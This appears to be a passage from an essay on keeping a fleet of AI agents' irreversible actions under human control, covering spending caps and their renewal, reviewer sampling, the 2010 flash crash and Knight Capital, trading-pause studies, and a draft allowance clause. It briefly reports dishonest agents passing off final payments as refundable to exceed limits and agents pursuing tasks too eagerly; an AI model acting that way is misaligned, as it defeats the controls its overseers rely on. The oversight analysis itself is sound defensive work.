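The shared budget let through only 14 per cent of the orders in the rush. Once it was empty, ordinary orders also had to wait for the next period. Allowing a separate authority to approve up to 50 more orders per period restored 93 per cent of the later work but added 75,000 dollars of possible loss. The method also depends on the estimates. When the software charged half the correct amount, 32 per cent of runs exceeded the limit, and when dishonest agents passed off final payments as refundable, 77 per cent did.

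### A cap is only as good as its renewal

After the members decide to revoke, a fleet-wide cap of n allows at most n more irreversible actions, however fast the agents act. Before the members discover the fault, the cap limits the total only if the fleet cannot get another n. When Mohammadi's budget simply refilled each period, an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72 per cent of it through.

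If a person reviews the fleet's work before each renewal and has a probability p of catching the fault, the expected number of irreversible actions before discovery is

```
n / p
```

With automatic renewal, p is zero and there is no limit. How large p can be depends on how much the reviewer checks. Suppose an allowance covers 800 irreversible actions, a little over an hour's work, and a member checks 20 of them chosen at random:

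| Fault | Chance that a review catches it | Expected actions before discovery | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 5% of actions; member recognises every wrong one | 64% | 1,250 | 62 |
| Affects 1% of actions; member recognises every wrong one | 18% | 4,400 | 44 |
| Affects 5% of actions; member recognises 13.6% of wrong ones | 13% | 6,300 | 310 |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, which may not apply to invoices. It shows that inattention can multiply the damage by five even if the cap stays the same. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* describes a proposal by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi to make people give their reasons before approving an AI system's work. This would slow renewals, but it would also make them harder to approve without looking.

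### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets faced the problem of machines acting faster than people before AI agents existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. One program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of large American companies. The program sold about 35,000 of them, worth 1.9 billion dollars, as prices fell, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate for the exchange that the market then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

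The pause stopped trading in one contract but did not stop the program that was selling it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51 and that a second crisis began at about 2:45. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

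US regulators responded with two kinds of automatic control. From June 2010, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved too quickly. In November, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before sending them. Their software must block orders that would exceed a preset limit for a customer or the whole firm, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated.

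Knight Capital, a large American broker, was subject to that rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still had old code that no longer detected when an order was complete, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

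Knight's staff had a chance to notice the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 am, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up. They spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

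As in OpenAI's September run, people left the machine running while they investigated, which allowed most of the damage. A faster switch would have helped only if someone had pressed it. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, so even a stop that took 35 seconds would have allowed some 52,000 more.

Knight had a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it, so the limit didn't reduce the loss. Knight ended up with positions worth about 6.65 billion dollars, and if they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Its compliance staff had earlier concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the market access rule, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

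### How well trading pauses work

The evidence on trading pauses is mixed. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq with similar price movements before the pause rule existed. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price. But prices fluctuated more before and after a pause, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

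Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found better results in Tokyo, where pauses reduced fluctuations and narrowed that gap. The Tokyo exchange sets its triggers in yen rather than percentages, so the same percentage change can pause trading in one share but not another. This let them compare shares under the same rules, without relying on data from an earlier period when the market may have worked differently. The benefits were weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a pause might matter most. Tokyo's pauses occur mainly at the start of the day and can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive.

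Market-wide halts raise a further concern, called the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make it more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicts this effect with a mathematical model and reports supporting data. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that two halts in January 2016 failed to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that operate such halts, reports the opposite for four American halts in March 2020. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* says that traders held back before those halts and prices stabilised afterwards.

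These studies measure how markets behave around a pause, not how much money a pause saves when a program malfunctions. A pause in a market also gives other traders time to place opposing orders, whereas a pause in a fleet gives the members only time to think. Software can also detect a sudden price change at once, but a wrong delivery address produces no comparable signal. The check before each order is the more useful precedent for the co-operative. Knight's case shows the cost of lacking one, though a single case can't show how often such checks prevent a loss.

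### Setting the limits in advance

One way for people to keep pace is to decide earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that machines may take at full speed and people review afterwards. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval first, and if it cannot wait for approval, it is unavailable to the machine.

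The formula supports this answer for reversible actions. If the members can still undo everything in the envelope after 2.5 hours, a 2.5-hour delay causes no irreversible harm. The delay can still cause other harm because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action may hurt people before anyone compensates for it. The envelope also needs limits for the whole fleet. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance (2026)* notes that an update from one supplier could change the behaviour of every agent built on its model at once. All 60 of the co-operative's agents could then start making the same mistake.

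The main burden comes from the actions outside the envelope. If members spent one minute reviewing each of the fleet's irreversible actions, the work would occupy 12 people continuously. The co-operative would lose much of the benefit of having agents, and tired reviewers would still miss many of the bad actions.

### Letting machines police machines

Others argue that people are too slow. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article about cyber-defence in The Cipher Brief, argues that software can speed up observation and analysis, but a person who has to decide will still hold up the response. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026.

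This argument is strongest where an opponent sets the pace, because a defender can't ask an attacker to slow down. The co-operative can slow its own agents unless a thief takes one over, and then an automatic stop is hard to avoid. The security company Check Point makes a similar distinction in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. It would stop a hijacked agent at once, but says that a more common problem is an agent that pursues its task too eagerly. In that case, it would block the unsafe step and suggest a safer one. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security controls.

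False stops are the main weakness of automatic control. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the right key but chose the fake one and lost its access. The damage was small because the system cut off only that agent, and only for 15 minutes. Check Point warns that if controls interrupt work too readily, people will look for ways around them.

If a real fault loses h euros a minute and a stopped fleet loses c euros a minute, stopping the fleet while someone investigates an alarm is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds c/h. If h is 500 and c is 20, both invented figures, the threshold is 4 per cent, so the members should stop the fleet even if they think the alarm is probably false. The loss from stopping, c, might exceed h for a hospital, or for the critical services that IT Brew warns a shutdown could disrupt.

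Frequent alarms change the result. A monitor with the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode would raise about 70 alarms an hour, true and false, in the co-operative's fleet. If each alarm stopped the fleet for ten minutes, the fleet would run for less than a minute between stops, or about 8 per cent of the time. An automatic monitor should therefore hold individual actions, and stop the whole fleet only for rarer signs of trouble, such as a surge in payments.

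### Withholding permissions that people cannot recall

The most cautious policy is to give an agent no permission that people can't withdraw in time. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that keeping a person in the loop with a kill switch has become impossible where it is most needed, because people can't follow what advanced agents are doing. Eurasia Review offers a test for military systems that any organisation could use. Under that test, control has failed if people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain harmful actions within the time the task requires.

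The co-operative could apply the test by timing its drills. If they show that a stop takes 40 minutes, an agent should not make payments that become final in ten. The rule is easy to understand and, unlike a monitor, doesn't depend on detecting the fault. But it works only if members know what each credential allows, and PocketOS's founder did not.

Applied strictly, though, it would prevent agents from sending any email, because nobody can undo an email that a customer has read. *Parallax (2026)* makes an exception for irreversible outside actions if a person approves each one, but that would again require 720 approvals an hour. OpenAI was able to pause some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, as Fortune reported, but a delivery business that stopped sending messages for that long would lose its customers.

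The three answers suit different actions. The co-operative could withhold permissions that could ruin it, such as access to its savings, and hold supplier payments for longer than a stop takes. Software could check the many small irreversible actions, with a limit on their total. A new clause, with invented figures, might read:

> 11. Fleet allowance. (a) The agents share an allowance of 800 irreversible actions and 5,000 euros. The enforcement point deducts each action before releasing it and holds further actions when either runs out. (b) No allowance renews automatically. A named member may issue a new one after checking 20 random actions and recording the reasons for renewal. (c) The enforcement point holds payments to suppliers for three hours before releasing them. (d) No agent may hold a permission whose effects become final before the members can stop them, unless the allowance covers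 those effects.

At normal speed, the fleet would use up 800 actions in about 67 minutes. If a fault made it ten times faster, it would use them up in under seven minutes and then stop taking irreversible actions, even if nobody had noticed the fault. The clause would also require about 22 reviews a day, including several at night. If no member is willing to do the night reviews, the agents will have to leave irreversible work until morning.
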